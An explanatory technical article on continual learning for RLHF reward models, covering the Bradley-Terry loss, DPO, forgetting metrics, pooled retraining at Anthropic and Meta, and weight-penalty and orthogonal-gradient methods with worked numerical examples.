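# Continual training of language-model reward models across successive preference datasets

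## Reward models, preference data and what forgetting means

Developers train a chat assistant by teaching a language model first to predict text, then to learn from written examples of good answers, and then to learn from human comparisons, in which a person reads a prompt with two answers and marks the better one. Each comparison is recorded as a preference pair, and a preference dataset is a collection of pairs from a single period, domain or labelling effort. Developers usually use these pairs in reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). They first fit a reward model, which gives any answer a numerical score, and then train the policy, the language model that writes the answers, to earn high scores.

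New comparisons keep arriving after the first round. Users ask about new subjects, a developer decides that the assistant should be more cautious or less wordy, and people change their minds about what a good answer is. The developer can retrain on old and new data together, which is expensive and requires access to everything collected so far. Or they can train the existing model further on the new pairs alone, which can damage what it learned from the earlier ones. Continual learning is the branch of machine learning that studies this damage and ways to avoid it. Much of the work on reward models does not address the problem. According to *Sailing by the Stars* (2025), a survey of the field, current methods often assume a fixed dataset and a predefined reward model.

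### From a preference pair to a score

Most reward models rest on the Bradley-Terry model, a statistical model of paired comparisons from 1952. It assumes that every answer has a hidden score r, and that the chance of a person choosing answer A over answer B depends only on the two scores:

P(A over B) = exp(r(A)) / (exp(r(A)) + exp(r(B))) = σ(r(A) − r(B))

Here σ(z) = 1 / (1 + exp(−z)) is the logistic function, which turns any number into a probability. The reward model is usually a language model with one extra layer that outputs a single number. Training minimises the average of −log σ(r(preferred) − r(rejected)) over all the pairs (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023, *Direct Preference Optimization*).

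Suppose someone asks how to get red wine out of a cotton tablecloth. Answer A recommends blotting, salt and cold water, answer B recommends scrubbing with hot water, and the labeller picks A. If the reward model scores A at 1.2 and B at 0.4, the gap is 0.8, so the model gives the labeller's choice a probability of σ(0.8) = 0.69, and the loss is −ln 0.69 = 0.37. If the scores were swapped, the probability would be 0.31 and the loss 1.17. The size of the loss gradient with respect to the gap is one minus the probability, which is 0.31 in the first case and 0.69 in the second, so the gradient is more than twice as large when the model ranks this pair wrongly.

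This loss never quite reaches zero. At a gap of 2.0 it is still 0.13, and more training on the same pair will widen the gap further. The loss also depends only on the difference between the two scores, so adding 5 to both, or any amount that depends on the prompt alone, doesn't change it. The raw scores of a reward model from January and another from June therefore have no common zero, and a developer who wants to compare the two models has to compare how they rank answers.

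### From scores to a policy

A policy that simply chased the highest score would drift towards odd answers, unlike anything in the preference data, where the reward model's scores mean little. The standard objective therefore subtracts a penalty:

maximise (expected reward) − β · KL(policy ‖ reference)

The reference model is an earlier model, normally the policy as it stood before this round of training. KL divergence measures how far the policy's distribution over answers has moved from the reference's, and β sets the price of moving. The objective has an exact solution:

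policy(y) = reference(y) · exp(r(y)/β) / Z

The optimal policy multiplies each answer's reference probability by exp(reward/β), then divides by Z so that the probabilities add up to one. If the reference model gives answer A a probability of 25% and answer B 75%, then with the scores above and β = 1 the optimal policy gives A 43%. With β = 0.2 it gives A 95%. Z can't be computed in practice because it is a sum over every answer the model could write, so reinforcement learning approaches the optimal policy by sampling answers, scoring them and adjusting the model's weights. The usual algorithm is proximal policy optimisation (PPO).

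Direct preference optimisation (DPO) uses the same formula to train a policy without a separate reward model. Rafailov and colleagues solved the formula for the reward, which gives r(y) = β · log(policy(y)/reference(y)) + β · log Z. Z depends on the prompt and not on the answer, so it cancels when one answer's reward is subtracted from the other's. With that difference in the Bradley-Terry loss, training adjusts the policy directly to raise the preferred answer's probability, relative to the reference, more than the rejected one's. In a test on summaries of Reddit posts, GPT-4 as judge favoured DPO's summaries over human-written ones about 61% of the time, against 57% for PPO at its best setting. The largest models in the paper had only 6 billion parameters.

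### When datasets arrive in order

The datasets are D1, D2 and so on, in order of arrival. *CPPO* (Zhang, Lei and colleagues, 2024) and *COPR* (2024) formalise the problem in nearly the same way. At stage t, training continues from the stage t − 1 policy, towards a reward r_t derived from D_t. The goal is a final policy that does well on all the datasets, although at stage t the developer has little or none of the earlier data. Zhang and colleagues justify that restriction by the cost of retraining and by data privacy.

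If each stage uses the previous policy as its reference, as in *COPR*, the exact solution chains together. After two stages the policy is proportional to

original(y) · exp((r_1(y) + r_2(y))/β)

The old reward is still there at full strength. On paper, then, later training can outweigh an earlier preference and can never erase it.

Real training falls short of this. The loss on D2 has no term for D1's prompts, so r_2 can take almost any value on them. The policy also trains only on D2's prompts, but it uses the same weights to answer every prompt. Weight changes that help with D2 will therefore also alter answers to D1's prompts, and the objective does not penalize these changes. A large loss of earlier learned behaviour from this cause is called catastrophic forgetting.

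A common remedy is replay, which mixes a small stored sample of old data into training on the new. *COPR*'s default is 5% of each earlier dataset. The stored pairs put D1 back into the loss, but the model then meets the same few pairs again and again, and since the loss never reaches zero it goes on widening their gaps. *COPR* treats this overfitting as a particular weakness of DPO with replay. Lopez-Paz and Ranzato (2017), in *Gradient Episodic Memory for Continual Learning*, expected the same trouble with image classifiers and used the stored examples differently, as a constraint. An update may lower the loss on an earlier task's examples but may not raise it, and when a proposed step would raise it, their method substitutes the nearest step that does not. On a sequence of tasks made from 100 classes of images, average accuracy rose from 0.487 with a memory of 200 examples to 0.654 with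 5,120. (Penalties on changes to individual weights are another remedy, which comes up with sequential updating of the reward model.)

All such remedies face a trade-off between stability, the retention of what a model has learned, and plasticity, its ability to learn more. Chaudhry, Dokania and colleagues (2018) named the failure of plasticity intransigence in *Riemannian Walk for Incremental Learning*. A model heavily constrained to preserve old behaviour forgets little but also learns little, and they report that forgetting and intransigence usually trade off against each other.

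### Three kinds of new data

How much stability a developer should want depends on what the new dataset contains.

A new preference dataset may cover a new domain, with unfamiliar prompts judged by the same standards as before. Zhang and colleagues tested this case by splitting human judgments of Reddit summaries into two datasets, the first from the relationships forum and the second from 28 other categories, including books, travel and cooking. A good summary in the first dataset is still good after the second arrives, so any drop in performance on the first is purely harmful.

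Or the dataset may add a new objective, so that labellers judge a different quality. Anthropic's HH-RLHF dataset has one subset for helpfulness and another for harmlessness. In *Beyond Uniform Forgetting*, Bhandari, Fay and colleagues (2026) trained an 8-billion-parameter Llama model on the helpfulness pairs with DPO and then tested it on the harmlessness pairs. Compared with its starting point, the model had moved towards the harmless answer on only 41.1% of them, where 50% would mean no net change. So the objectives interfere. The researchers found no pairs with flipped labels between the two subsets, and concluded that the conflict comes mainly from differences in the subsets' data distributions. The evidence for that is weaker than it sounds, because the subsets share under 1% of their prompts, which left few pairs whose labels could have flipped. Still, the data don't rule out a single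 model that satisfies both objectives.

The third possibility is a reversed judgment, where the same choice gets the opposite label. Zhang and colleagues give the example of COVID-19, where official policy and public opinion changed between the first outbreak, widespread infection and herd immunity. An answer about large gatherings that labellers favoured at the start might lose the same comparison three years later. Wu, Luo and colleagues (2024), in *Continual Learning for Large Language Models*, also distinguish this case, saying that a shift in society's values calls for unlearning outdated notions, while a new group of users or a new type of value calls for adding to what the model has. At the time, they wrote, nobody had explored unlearning in preference learning.

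The chained formula handles reversals in preference poorly. If r_1 favours A over B by 0.8 and r_2, after opinion has turned, favours B over A by 0.8, the two rewards sum to zero. Even with perfect training at both stages, the policy only returns to the odds it had before any preference training, with no net shift towards B.

### Measuring what a model has lost

Lopez-Paz and Ranzato supplied the standard bookkeeping. Set aside a test set from every dataset, and after each training stage test the model on all of them. Write R(i, j) for the accuracy on dataset j after training has got as far as dataset i. For a reward model, accuracy is the share of test pairs in which the preferred answer gets the higher score. With T datasets:

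- average accuracy is the mean of R(T, j) over all the datasets;
- backward transfer is the mean of R(T, j) − R(j, j) over every dataset except the last, so a negative value means that later training did harm;
- the forgetting measure, from Chaudhry and colleagues, is the best accuracy the model had on dataset j at any earlier stage minus R(T, j), again averaged over every dataset except the last.

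Zhang and colleagues' reward model, with no protection against forgetting, makes a small real example.

| Training so far | Accuracy on D1 (relationships) | Accuracy on D2 (other forums) |
|---|---|---|
| D1 | 74.4% | not reported |
| D1, then D2 | 69.7% | 75.0% |

Average accuracy at the end is (69.7 + 75.0)/2 = 72.3%. Backward transfer is 69.7 − 74.4 = −4.7 points, and forgetting is 4.7 points. With 45,148 test pairs for D1, sampling error is around a fifth of a point, so the drop is no fluke of the test set. It is also some way from a collapse. Guessing would score 50%, and the model kept about four fifths of its advantage over guessing. (Lopez-Paz and Ranzato reserve the word "catastrophic" for large negative transfer, without a threshold.)

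With only two datasets, forgetting is backward transfer with the sign changed, but in longer sequences the two can differ. Chaudhry and colleagues give the example of a hypothetical model whose accuracy on its first task is 0.7, 0.8, 0.6 and 0.5 over four stages. Backward transfer is the final accuracy minus the initial accuracy, which is −0.2. Forgetting is the peak accuracy minus the final accuracy, which is 0.3 because it includes the loss of the 0.1 gained at the second stage.

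Chaudhry and colleagues measure intransigence as the accuracy of a model trained on all the data at once minus the accuracy of the sequential model, both on the newest dataset. Zhang and colleagues trained one reward model on all the pairs, and it reached 75.9% on D2, compared with 75.0% for the sequential model. But it had 6.7 billion parameters and the sequential model had 1.3 billion, so even this 0.9-point gap may be due to size.

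None of these numbers accounts for the kind of data. Suppose D2 consisted of D1's pairs with every label reversed. A reward model that had scored 75% on D1 and then learned the new labels to 75% accuracy would score 25% on the old ones. Backward transfer would be −50 points, even though the update did exactly what the developer wanted.

### Why the reward model and the policy forget separately

In RLHF, the reward model and the policy are separate networks trained in separate steps, and either can forget old preferences while the other retains them. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Kaufmann, Weng and colleagues, 2023) lists the ability to evaluate the reward model in isolation as one benefit of this separation. The figures in the table come from testing the reward model alone.

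A reward model that forgets harms the policy indirectly. The existing policy still answers D1's prompts well, but the next round of reinforcement learning scores its answers with the reward model that has forgotten, and can train good behaviour out of the policy. Methods that protect only the policy are vulnerable to this. Zhang and colleagues' own derivation assumes that the new reward model scores answers to old prompts about as the previous one did.

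The policy can also forget while the reward model stays fixed. *Robust Policy Optimization to Prevent Catastrophic Forgetting* (2026) tracks the safety reward of Mistral and Qwen models as ordinary fine-tuning on Alpaca, a dataset of general instructions, moves them away from their safety-trained state. These experiments concern the loss of safety guardrails and involve no new preference data.

Researchers disagree about whether reinforcement learning makes a policy less prone to forgetting. *Retaining by Doing* (2025) found substantially less forgetting with reinforcement learning than with supervised fine-tuning across several tasks and model families, and attributes the difference to the model training on answers it has just written itself. *RL Forgets! Towards Continual Policy Optimization* (2026) reports catastrophic forgetting under both methods on a new benchmark of reasoning over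 images and text. It suggests that earlier studies found less forgetting because older test sets may have been in the models' pretraining data, which would hide the loss. Neither paper directly studies successive preference datasets, so a developer would be unwise to rely on reinforcement learning alone to protect the policy.

Measuring a policy's forgetting is also harder, because a policy has no accuracy in the sense above. *COPR* instead uses a preference score between 0 and 1 from an automatic judge, so the result is only as reliable as the judge. If the judge were the latest reward model and it had forgotten D1, the policy's lapses on D1 could go unnoticed. Zhang and colleagues avoided this by scoring their policies with the larger model trained on all the pairs.

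With DPO, the two kinds of forgetting merge because one set of weights is both the policy and the implicit reward model. The choice of reference model then becomes important. In training, Bhandari and colleagues used the model produced by the previous stage as each stage's reference, so the objective measures change relative to a different model at each stage. For evaluation, they used the original model as a fixed reference, which puts the margins from all stages on one scale.

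## Retraining on all the data each time

Pooled retraining is the simplest protection against forgetting. The developer adds each new preference dataset to the old ones, fits a fresh reward model to the whole collection and then trains the policy again. At stage t, the reward model minimises the Bradley-Terry loss over every pair from D1 to Dt. *Statistical Foundations of Reinforcement Learning* (2026) presents online RLHF in this form, with one new pair per round and an extra regularising term in the loss.

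### The case for pooling

The loss is a sum over pairs, and a sum comes out the same in any order. A developer who pooled the helpfulness comparisons first and the harmlessness comparisons second would fit the same reward model as one who did it the other way round, apart from the randomness of training. The old prompts also stay in the loss, which removes the main cause of forgetting, so researchers who test sequential methods usually treat a model trained on everything at once as the upper bound. (Order does matter in one respect. Labellers in the second round compare answers that the first round's policy wrote, so a different start would have produced a different pool.)

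Pooling also lets a developer correct one round's errors in the next. According to *RLHF Deciphered* (2024), a survey, reward models become unreliable at high scores because they are trained on answers from the initial model, few of which deserve a high score. Once a policy starts to exploit those scores, the developer can have people compare its answers and add the comparisons to the pool used to train the next reward model.

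Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi (2025), in *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF*, tested this loop in simulation. A reward model with 7 billion parameters replaced the human labellers, a much smaller policy wrote the answers, and still smaller reward models were trained on the labels. Each of the four rounds added comparisons on 1,000 instructions. They trained some reward models on the latest round alone, some on all rounds together, and some on a sample from all rounds that kept the dataset the same size. The simulated labeller gave the highest scores to policies from the runs that used all the data, most clearly at moderate distances from the starting policy. Sampling did slightly better than using the latest round alone. All three methods did better than a single round of training, after which the simulated labeller's scores turned negative once the policy had moved far enough from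 its starting point.

Restarting each round from the policy as it was before any preference training was the most robust choice. When the researchers instead continued from the previous round's policy, the policy over-fitted to the reward model in the second round and never recovered.

This is decent evidence for pooling in general, but weaker evidence that old data is valuable. By the fourth round, the pooled reward model had four times as many pairs as the models it was compared with, and more data reduces this kind of error regardless of its age. The simulated labeller's preferences also stayed fixed, so no old label could be out of date.

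### Anthropic's weekly loop

Bai, Jones and colleagues (2022), in *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, ran a pooled loop with real labellers at Anthropic. They called their reward models preference models, and updated them roughly weekly for about five weeks. Each turn of the loop had four steps:

1. The researchers trained the best policy they could and put it in a chat interface.
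2. Crowdworkers asked it for help with any text-based task, and at each turn picked the more helpful and honest of two answers.
3. The researchers mixed the new comparisons with the existing ones and trained new preference models on the mixture.
4. They trained new policies against those preference models, put them in the interface and began again.

They called this "online" training, but they trained a new model each time rather than continuing with the old one. Reinforcement learning tends to make a policy's answers less varied, which would have made the comparisons repetitive, so they kept several snapshots from different weeks in the interface at once. By the end the mixture looked like this:

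| Source of the answers | Helpfulness comparisons | Harmlessness comparisons |
|---|---|---|
| A 52-billion-parameter model before reinforcement learning | 44,000 | 42,000 |
| The same model, with an early preference model picking the best of several answers (usually 16) | 52,000 | 2,000 |
| Successive policies from the weekly loop | 22,000 | none |

The loop supplied about one in seven comparisons, none of them on harmlessness, so every weekly model learned about harmlessness from the older data.

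Crowdworkers clearly preferred the policies from the loop to policies trained only on the earlier data. But the loop's policies also had about 20% more data and better training settings, so Bai and colleagues ran a controlled test on helpfulness alone. They trained two policies with identical settings on about 44,000 comparisons each. One dataset came entirely from the initial model's answers, and the other took about 15,000 comparisons from each of the three sources. Crowdworkers clearly preferred the policy trained on the mixture, so the amount of data alone doesn't explain the gain. But the mixture included both the best-of-several answers and the loop's, so the test can't separate their contributions. The researchers also thought their crowdworkers had probably improved during the project.

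Their final preference model ranked 74% of held-out pairs correctly when the answers came from the initial model, 70% when they were best-of-several answers, and 67% when they came from the loop. They attributed the decline to the difficulty of telling two good answers apart.

### Llama 2's fourteen batches

A year later, Meta's researchers worked on a much larger scale for *Llama 2* (2023), collecting 1.4 million comparisons in fourteen weekly batches that grew from 5,561 in the first to 249,356 in the last. Before each new round of tuning, they gathered comparisons of the latest model's answers. They considered this necessary because a reward model's accuracy can fall quickly once the policy's answers stop resembling those the reward model trained on.

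They held back 1,000 comparisons from each batch for testing, and trained reward models of several sizes on the growing collection. Accuracy generally rose with the amount of data and had not levelled off by the end. The final helpfulness model ranked 63.2% of the helpfulness test pairs correctly. Near-ties lowered this score. The model ranked 80.7% of pairs correctly where the labeller had called one answer significantly better, but only 54.7% where the labeller saw almost no difference. Near-ties became far more common in later batches as the policy improved, so a falling score on recent batches needn't mean a worse reward model.

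Meta trained its helpfulness model on all of its helpfulness comparisons, plus an equal amount of data sampled from its safety comparisons and public datasets. The safety model trained on a mix of 90% safety data and 10% helpfulness data. Meta had used the public datasets to get started and kept them because its researchers saw no harm in doing so.

They were less careful with the policy at first. Through the third version, they trained each policy only on high-scoring answers sampled from the version before it, and the third version was worse than its predecessors at writing rhyming verse. For later versions, they added the best answers from all earlier rounds. They say this solved the problem but give no figures.

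### What newer model reports describe

Meta ran six rounds of post-training for Llama 3. According to *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024), it trained the reward model on all the preference data available at the time, but used only the latest batches for DPO.

Several reports from 2025 and 2026 describe a standing blend of preference data that developers reuse and occasionally top up, rather than a weekly loop or a long run of batches. Nvidia's *Nemotron 3 Nano* (2025) used a generative reward model, a language model that judges answers by writing out an assessment. It was trained on the existing HelpSteer3 preference dataset, a subset of user votes from the Arena comparison site, and synthetic safety data. *Nemotron-Cascade 2* (2026) reused the same RLHF dataset. *Nemotron 3.5 Super and Lightning* (October 2026) used a blend similar to that of an earlier Nemotron model, with newly collected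 preference data added. *Olmo 3* (2025), an open model, used DPO on a mix of pairs labelled by a heuristic and pairs judged by GPT.

Meta's social chatbots are the nearest recent relative of the weekly loop. Nie, Guan and colleagues (2026), in *CharacterFlywheel*, describe fifteen versions of the model behind the characters that people talk to on Instagram, WhatsApp and Messenger, built between January 2024 and April 2025. In late 2024 the team trained a succession of reward models, each on all the batches to date, and tested them on every batch. These are the accuracies on pairs taken from existing conversations:

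| Training data up to | September batch | October batch | November batch | December batch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 23 September | 72.5% | 57.2% | 55.8% | 57.5% |
| 18 October | 71.5% | 72.1% | 55.7% | 55.5% |
| 18 November | 73.2% | 74.3% | 72.5% | 61.9% |
| 29 December | 74.2% | 73.5% | 75.4% | 74.2% |

Reward models did only modestly better than guessing on batches they had not trained on, so each batch brought something new. Performance on the old batches still held up, with backward transfer of +2.0 points over the first three, whereas the unprotected sequential reward model in the previous section's example lost 4.7. The datasets differ, so the size of the gap means little, but defenders of pooling would predict the positive sign.

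Nie and colleagues attribute the lack of conflict between batches to their annotation guidelines, which they kept almost unchanged. The topics users raised and the model's answers changed over those months, but the standard of judgment hardly did, which makes the batches easier to pool.

### What it costs to keep everything

Retraining on all the data each time repeats a lot of computation. If a developer had received Llama 2's batches and trained a new reward model from scratch each week, passing once over everything collected so far, it would have processed 6.6 million comparisons over the fourteen weeks. That is 4.7 times as many as a model that saw each comparison once. With equal-sized batches the factor would have been 7.5, and it grows with the number of rounds. The developer must then also retrain the policy by sampling and scoring answers, and *RLHF Deciphered* calls the full cycle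 expensive and time-consuming.

The developer also has to keep the conversations behind every pair for as long as retraining continues. When the conversations come from real users, they can contain names, illnesses and quarrels. Nie and colleagues run automatic checks for high-risk identifiers before any conversation reaches a labeller or a training set, but no such filter catches everything, and a larger archive contains more identifiers that it could miss. A company that promises to delete conversations after a fixed period can't include older ones in the pool. Pooling does make it easier to honour a user's deletion request, because the developer can remove the pairs and train the next reward model from a checkpoint that wasn't trained on them. A model already updated on them sequentially would still be influenced by them.

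The answers in old pairs also often come from models much weaker than the current one. Comparing two clumsy answers gives a reward model little information about what separates two good ones, which is why newer answers did better in Anthropic's controlled test. *Olmo 3*, however, reports that a first attempt to modernise earlier preference data by having better models write the answers brought no improvement, and that a strong contrast between the two answers in a pair mattered more. An old pair with an obvious winner may therefore be more useful than a new near-tie, so age alone is a poor reason to discard it.

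Pooling also keeps comparisons made under old instructions to labellers. In Anthropic's harmlessness work, crowdworkers tried to provoke bad behaviour and picked the *more* harmful of two answers, which made each conversation more harmful as it went on. The data therefore taught the policy what to avoid but hardly ever showed a skilful reply to a harmful request. Bai and colleagues decided that future labellers should pick the best answer instead, but a developer who pools the old and new data would still be training on 44,000 comparisons made the old way.

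### When the old majority is out of date

The most serious objection concerns reversed judgments. Suppose the pool contains 8,000 old comparisons between answers A and B to the same question, and 90% of them favour A. Opinion then changes, and 80% of 2,000 new comparisons favour B.

| | For A | For B |
|---|---|---|
| Old comparisons | 7,200 | 800 |
| New comparisons | 400 | 1,600 |
| Pool | 7,600 | 2,400 |

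The reward model has a single score gap for this pair of answers. If p is the probability it gives to A winning, the total loss is −7,600 ln p − 2,400 ln(1 − p), which is lowest at p = 0.76. Four in five people now prefer B, but the reward model still scores A higher than B by ln(0.76/0.24) = 1.15.

The policy then magnifies the mistake. If the reference model assigns A and B equal probability, the optimal policy with β = 0.2 chooses A 99.7% of the time. The developer may not notice, because the reward model would be right 76% of the time on a test set drawn from the pool in the same proportions, which is respectable compared with the models above. On the new comparisons, it would be right 20% of the time.

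If each new comparison has weight w, A has 7,200 + 400w and B has 800 + 1,600w. These totals are equal when 6,400 = 1,200w, so B wins only if w is greater than about 5.33. Without reweighting, the developer would need more than 10,667 new comparisons with the same split, which is more than all the old data.

Sequential updating doesn't necessarily avoid this problem. Under the chained formula from the previous section, with β = 1, a policy that starts with even odds would still choose A 69% of the time.

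The problem is usually milder in practice than in the example, because real pools seldom contain thousands of comparisons of the same two answers and data collection often speeds up. The first seven of Llama 2's fourteen batches made up only a fifth of the total data.

### How defenders of pooling reply

One remedy is to give recent data more weight. In the example, a weight of 10 brings B to 60%, and B approaches the true 80% only as the weight grows without limit. Heavy weights waste data, since a weight of 10 leaves the 10,000 comparisons with about as much statistical information as 3,800 equally weighted ones, by the usual formula for effective sample size (the square of the summed weights, divided by the sum of their squares). Heavy weights also make the result depend on a small group of labellers, and labellers differ in their judgements. Anthropic's researchers agreed with their own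 crowdworkers only about 63% of the time. Weighting the whole new dataset also discounts old comparisons on every subject, including the many on which opinions have not changed.

A developer can avoid that last problem by adding data only where something has gone wrong. Nie and colleagues found that their reward model favoured English answers to people writing in Hindi, and collected extra pairs to correct it. The extra pairs and new fine-tuning data together cut wrong-language replies from 75% to 1.5% on a hard test set. This worked because the fault was easy to recognise, whereas a shift in opinion can go unnoticed until someone asks people the old question again.

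Dropping the old data fixes the problem in the example, since a reward model trained only on the new comparisons gives B its 80%. But it also discards everything else in the old data. Wolf and colleagues got worse policies from the latest round alone than from the full pool, and Anthropic's last five weeks of data contained no harmlessness comparisons. Deleting only the outdated pairs would be better, if the developer can identify them.

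The remaining option is to include the date of each comparison in the reward model's input. The model can then favour A for the old date and B for the new one, fitting both datasets exactly without discarding any data, and the developer supplies today's date when scoring answers. But other things change along with the date. Llama 2's later batches had longer conversations, harder prompts and stronger answers, and a reward model could learn to associate the effects of any of these with the date. Today's date will also be later than every date in the training data, so the model has to extrapolate. On a subject where nobody has collected comparisons since opinion changed, it can extrapolate only from the old ones.

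## Updating the reward model in sequence

Pooling requires the old comparisons, which a developer may not have because a deletion deadline has passed or another company collected them. Zhang and colleagues mention developers who adapt an open chat model such as Vicuna to a special domain, like games, without permission to use its original training data. A developer without the old comparisons can continue training the existing reward model on the new ones alone.

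Saving computation is the other reason to update in place, and it matters more as updates become more frequent. In *Efficient Exploration at Scale*, Asghari, Chute and colleagues at Google DeepMind (2026) updated a 9-billion-parameter reward model and the policy after every 64 comparisons. They compared this with training a fresh reward model on all the data so far after every 25,600 comparisons. They write that retraining more often gives better policies but becomes "computationally onerous". Over their 200,000 comparisons, starting afresh after every 64 would mean fitting 3,125 reward models and processing 313 million comparisons, about 1,560 times as many as a single pass.

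Their full system needed fewer than 20,000 comparisons to match a policy trained on 200,000 at once. It also used the reward model's uncertainty to choose which answers to compare, so the reduction can't be attributed to in-place updating alone. The reward model had little opportunity to forget. The prompts came in random order, and one simulated labeller built on Gemini 1.5 Pro judged all the answers, so each batch covered the same subjects by the same standards as the last. The researchers did not measure accuracy on earlier batches. Real preference datasets differ from each other more than these batches did, so a reward model trained on them in sequence needs some protection against forgetting.

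### Penalising changes to the weights

One form of protection adds a penalty to the loss on the new data:

loss(θ) = new-data loss(θ) + (λ/2) · Σ Ω_i · (θ_i − old θ_i)²

Here θ_i is one of the model's weights, Ω_i is the importance of that weight to the old data, and λ sets the overall strength of the penalty. If every Ω_i equals one, this is a plain L2 penalty, which pulls all the weights equally hard towards their old values.

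Suppose the model has a single weight θ. The loss on the old data was lowest at θ = 1, and the loss on the new data is ½(θ − 3)², which is lowest at θ = 3. With Ω = 1, the penalised loss is lowest at θ = (3 + λ)/(1 + λ).

| Penalty strength λ | Weight after the update |
|---|---|
| 0 | 3.00 |
| 0.5 | 2.33 |
| 1 | 2.00 |
| 3 | 1.50 |
| 9 | 1.20 |
| 99 | 1.02 |

If the old loss was ½a(θ − 1)², pooled retraining would minimise the sum of the two losses and give θ = (3 + a)/(1 + a). Here a is the curvature of the old loss, meaning how steeply it rises as the weight moves away from 1. A penalty with λ = a gives the same answer without any old data.

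The loss of a large model has very different curvatures for different weights, and the plain L2 penalty ignores this. Suppose two weights each have an old optimum of 1 and a new optimum of 3, and both losses are quadratic. The old loss has a curvature of 9 for the first weight and 0.1 for the second, while the new loss has a curvature of 1 for both. An L2 penalty with λ = 1 moves both weights to 2, and the old and new losses then add up to 5.55. If each weight's penalty is instead scaled by an Ω_i equal to its old-loss curvature, the first weight moves to 1.2, the second moves to 2.82, and the total is 1.98. The second weight can move further because it barely affects the old loss.

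Elastic weight consolidation (EWC), a method from 2017, estimates these curvatures with the Fisher information, a measure of how sharply the model's predicted probabilities respond to each weight. For a reward model with the Bradley-Terry loss, this works out as

Ω_i = average over old pairs of p(1 − p) · (∂gap/∂θ_i)²

where the gap is the difference between the two scores and p is the probability that the model gives to the preferred answer. The factor p(1 − p) is 0.25 for a pair the model can't separate and 0.045 for a pair with a gap of 3, so close calls influence the importances much more than clear wins. Long training on the old pairs, which keeps widening the gaps, therefore tends to weaken the protection.

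Memory-aware synapses (MAS), from 2018, uses the sensitivity of the model's output and needs no labels. The usual version takes the gradient of the squared output, which for a reward model gives

Ω_i = average over answers of |∂(r²)/∂θ_i|

Estimating parameter importances from the gradient of the squared score, r², is awkward for reward models because the zero point of their scores is arbitrary. The gradient of r² is 2r times the gradient of r, so an answer that happens to score near zero contributes almost nothing to the importances. A developer can avoid this problem by instead averaging the magnitude of the gradient of the score gap between the two answers in each preference pair.

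With either method, the developer computes the importances from the old data and can then delete it. Only each weight's old value and importance need to be kept, which for a model with 1.3 billion weights comes to 2.6 billion numbers, however many comparisons there were. But the penalty approximates the old loss well only near the old weights, and a long series of updates can move the model far from them. The developer also has to choose λ, and can't measure how much a given value preserves without keeping at least an old test set. *RAIE* (2026), a paper on recommender systems built from language models, points out that penalties still require repeated gradient updates on a large model, which take a lot of computation.

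### A test on Reddit summaries

Zhang and colleagues also ran their Reddit experiment with MAS. They trained the reward model for five passes over the 52,243 comparisons from the relationships forum, then five over the 40,291 from the other forums, with and without the MAS penalty.

| Reward model | Accuracy on the relationships forum | Accuracy on the other forums |
|---|---|---|
| After the first dataset | 74.4% | not reported |
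| After both, no protection | 69.7% | 75.0% |
| After both, with MAS | 72.0% | 74.8% |
| Larger model trained on all the data | 76.2% | 75.9% |

MAS cut forgetting from 4.7 points to 2.4 and barely reduced learning. The 0.1-point loss on the other forums is within the sampling error for 38,481 test pairs, while the 2.3-point gain on the relationships forum is about ten times the sampling error there. However, the table has no error bars, and two training runs with different random seeds can differ by more than the test set's sampling error.

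The result is limited evidence about plasticity. The labelers for both datasets judged summaries by the same standards, so the model may have been fairly accurate on the other forums before it was trained on any comparisons from them. Without a measurement of that earlier accuracy, we can't tell how much the model had to learn in the second round, or whether a penalty this strong would have interfered with learning something harder.

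The larger model's higher accuracy on both test sets may again be due to its size. On the relationships forum, it scored 1.8 points higher than even the small model immediately after training on the first dataset, and the table includes no pooled model of the same size as the sequential ones.

Protecting the reward model also reduced forgetting in the policy. Zhang and colleagues used ordinary PPO to train policies against the reward model with and without MAS. After the second round, the policy's score from the larger model on the relationships forum had dropped by 0.144 without MAS and by 0.080 with it. Retraining both networks on pooled data gave a drop of 0.061. All three drops are small compared with the score of about 2.6 after the first round, but they suggest that a developer can prevent much of the policy's forgetting by protecting the reward model alone.

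### Removing the part of an update that conflicts

Orthogonal gradient descent changes the direction of each training step and adds nothing to the loss. In the version that *HPSv3++* uses, the developer computes one gradient on a batch of new data, g_new, and another on a batch of old data, g_ref. If their inner product is positive, a step that helps with the new data also helps with the old, and training proceeds as usual. Otherwise the developer replaces g_new with

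g_new − (g_new · g_ref / ‖g_ref‖²) · g_ref

If a model has two weights, with g_ref = (1, 1) and g_new = (−3, 1), the inner product is −2, so the ordinary step would raise the old loss. The formula gives (−2, 2), whose inner product with g_ref is zero, so a small step in that direction leaves the old loss about where it was. With one old dataset, Lopez-Paz and Ranzato's constraint would choose the same step, because it is the closest to the ordinary step that approximately avoids raising the old loss.

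The guarantee holds only for small steps and only on the old batch used to compute g_ref, and a batch of a few dozen pairs gives a noisy estimate of the gradient on a large dataset. This version also needs old data at every step. The original 2019 method stores gradient directions from the old data and then no longer needs that data, but each stored direction is as large as the model.

### HPSv3++, an image reward model

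*HPSv3++* (2026) describes the fullest recent use of the method on a reward model, in this case one that scores pictures generated from text prompts. Its predecessor, HPSv3, was trained on pictures by older generators and scored those by newer ones inaccurately, sometimes giving high scores to poor or off-topic pictures. The researchers collected new comparisons of pictures by Qwen-Image, a recent generator, with separate labels for aesthetic quality and for faithfulness to the prompt. They then trained an 8-billion-parameter version of HPSv3 for one pass over 191,466 of the new pairs, using the 285,000 old training pairs to compute g_ref. They followed this with a second stage, described below.

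| Version | Old test set | New pairs, aesthetic quality | New pairs, faithfulness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original HPSv3 | 76.9% | 74.5% | 73.3% |
| HPSv3 on a newer base model | 77.6% | 67.2% | 67.4% |
| After orthogonal gradient training | 76.5% | 74.7% | 79.8% |
| After the second stage | 86.7% | 79.1% | 88.1% |

After orthogonal gradient training, the reward model scored 1.1 points lower on the old test set and 7.5 and 12.4 points higher on the new ones. The researchers conclude that the method is effective at preventing forgetting, but their experiment can't show that because they didn't compare it with ordinary fine-tuning on the same new pairs. They used a very low learning rate and about 3,000 steps, and ordinary fine-tuning with those settings might also have caused little forgetting.

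The gain on aesthetic quality is also doubtful. Moving HPSv3 to the newer base model had lowered its accuracy there from 74.5% to 67.2%, so the new training mostly recovered that loss and ended 0.2 points above the original. The comparison slightly favors the original HPSv3, because the researchers had used it to clean the new labels. They discarded a pair whenever HPSv3 and a second automatic judge both disagreed with the human, which removed 29% of the aesthetic pairs and about a third of the faithfulness pairs. This filtering raises HPSv3's measured accuracy on the remaining pairs.

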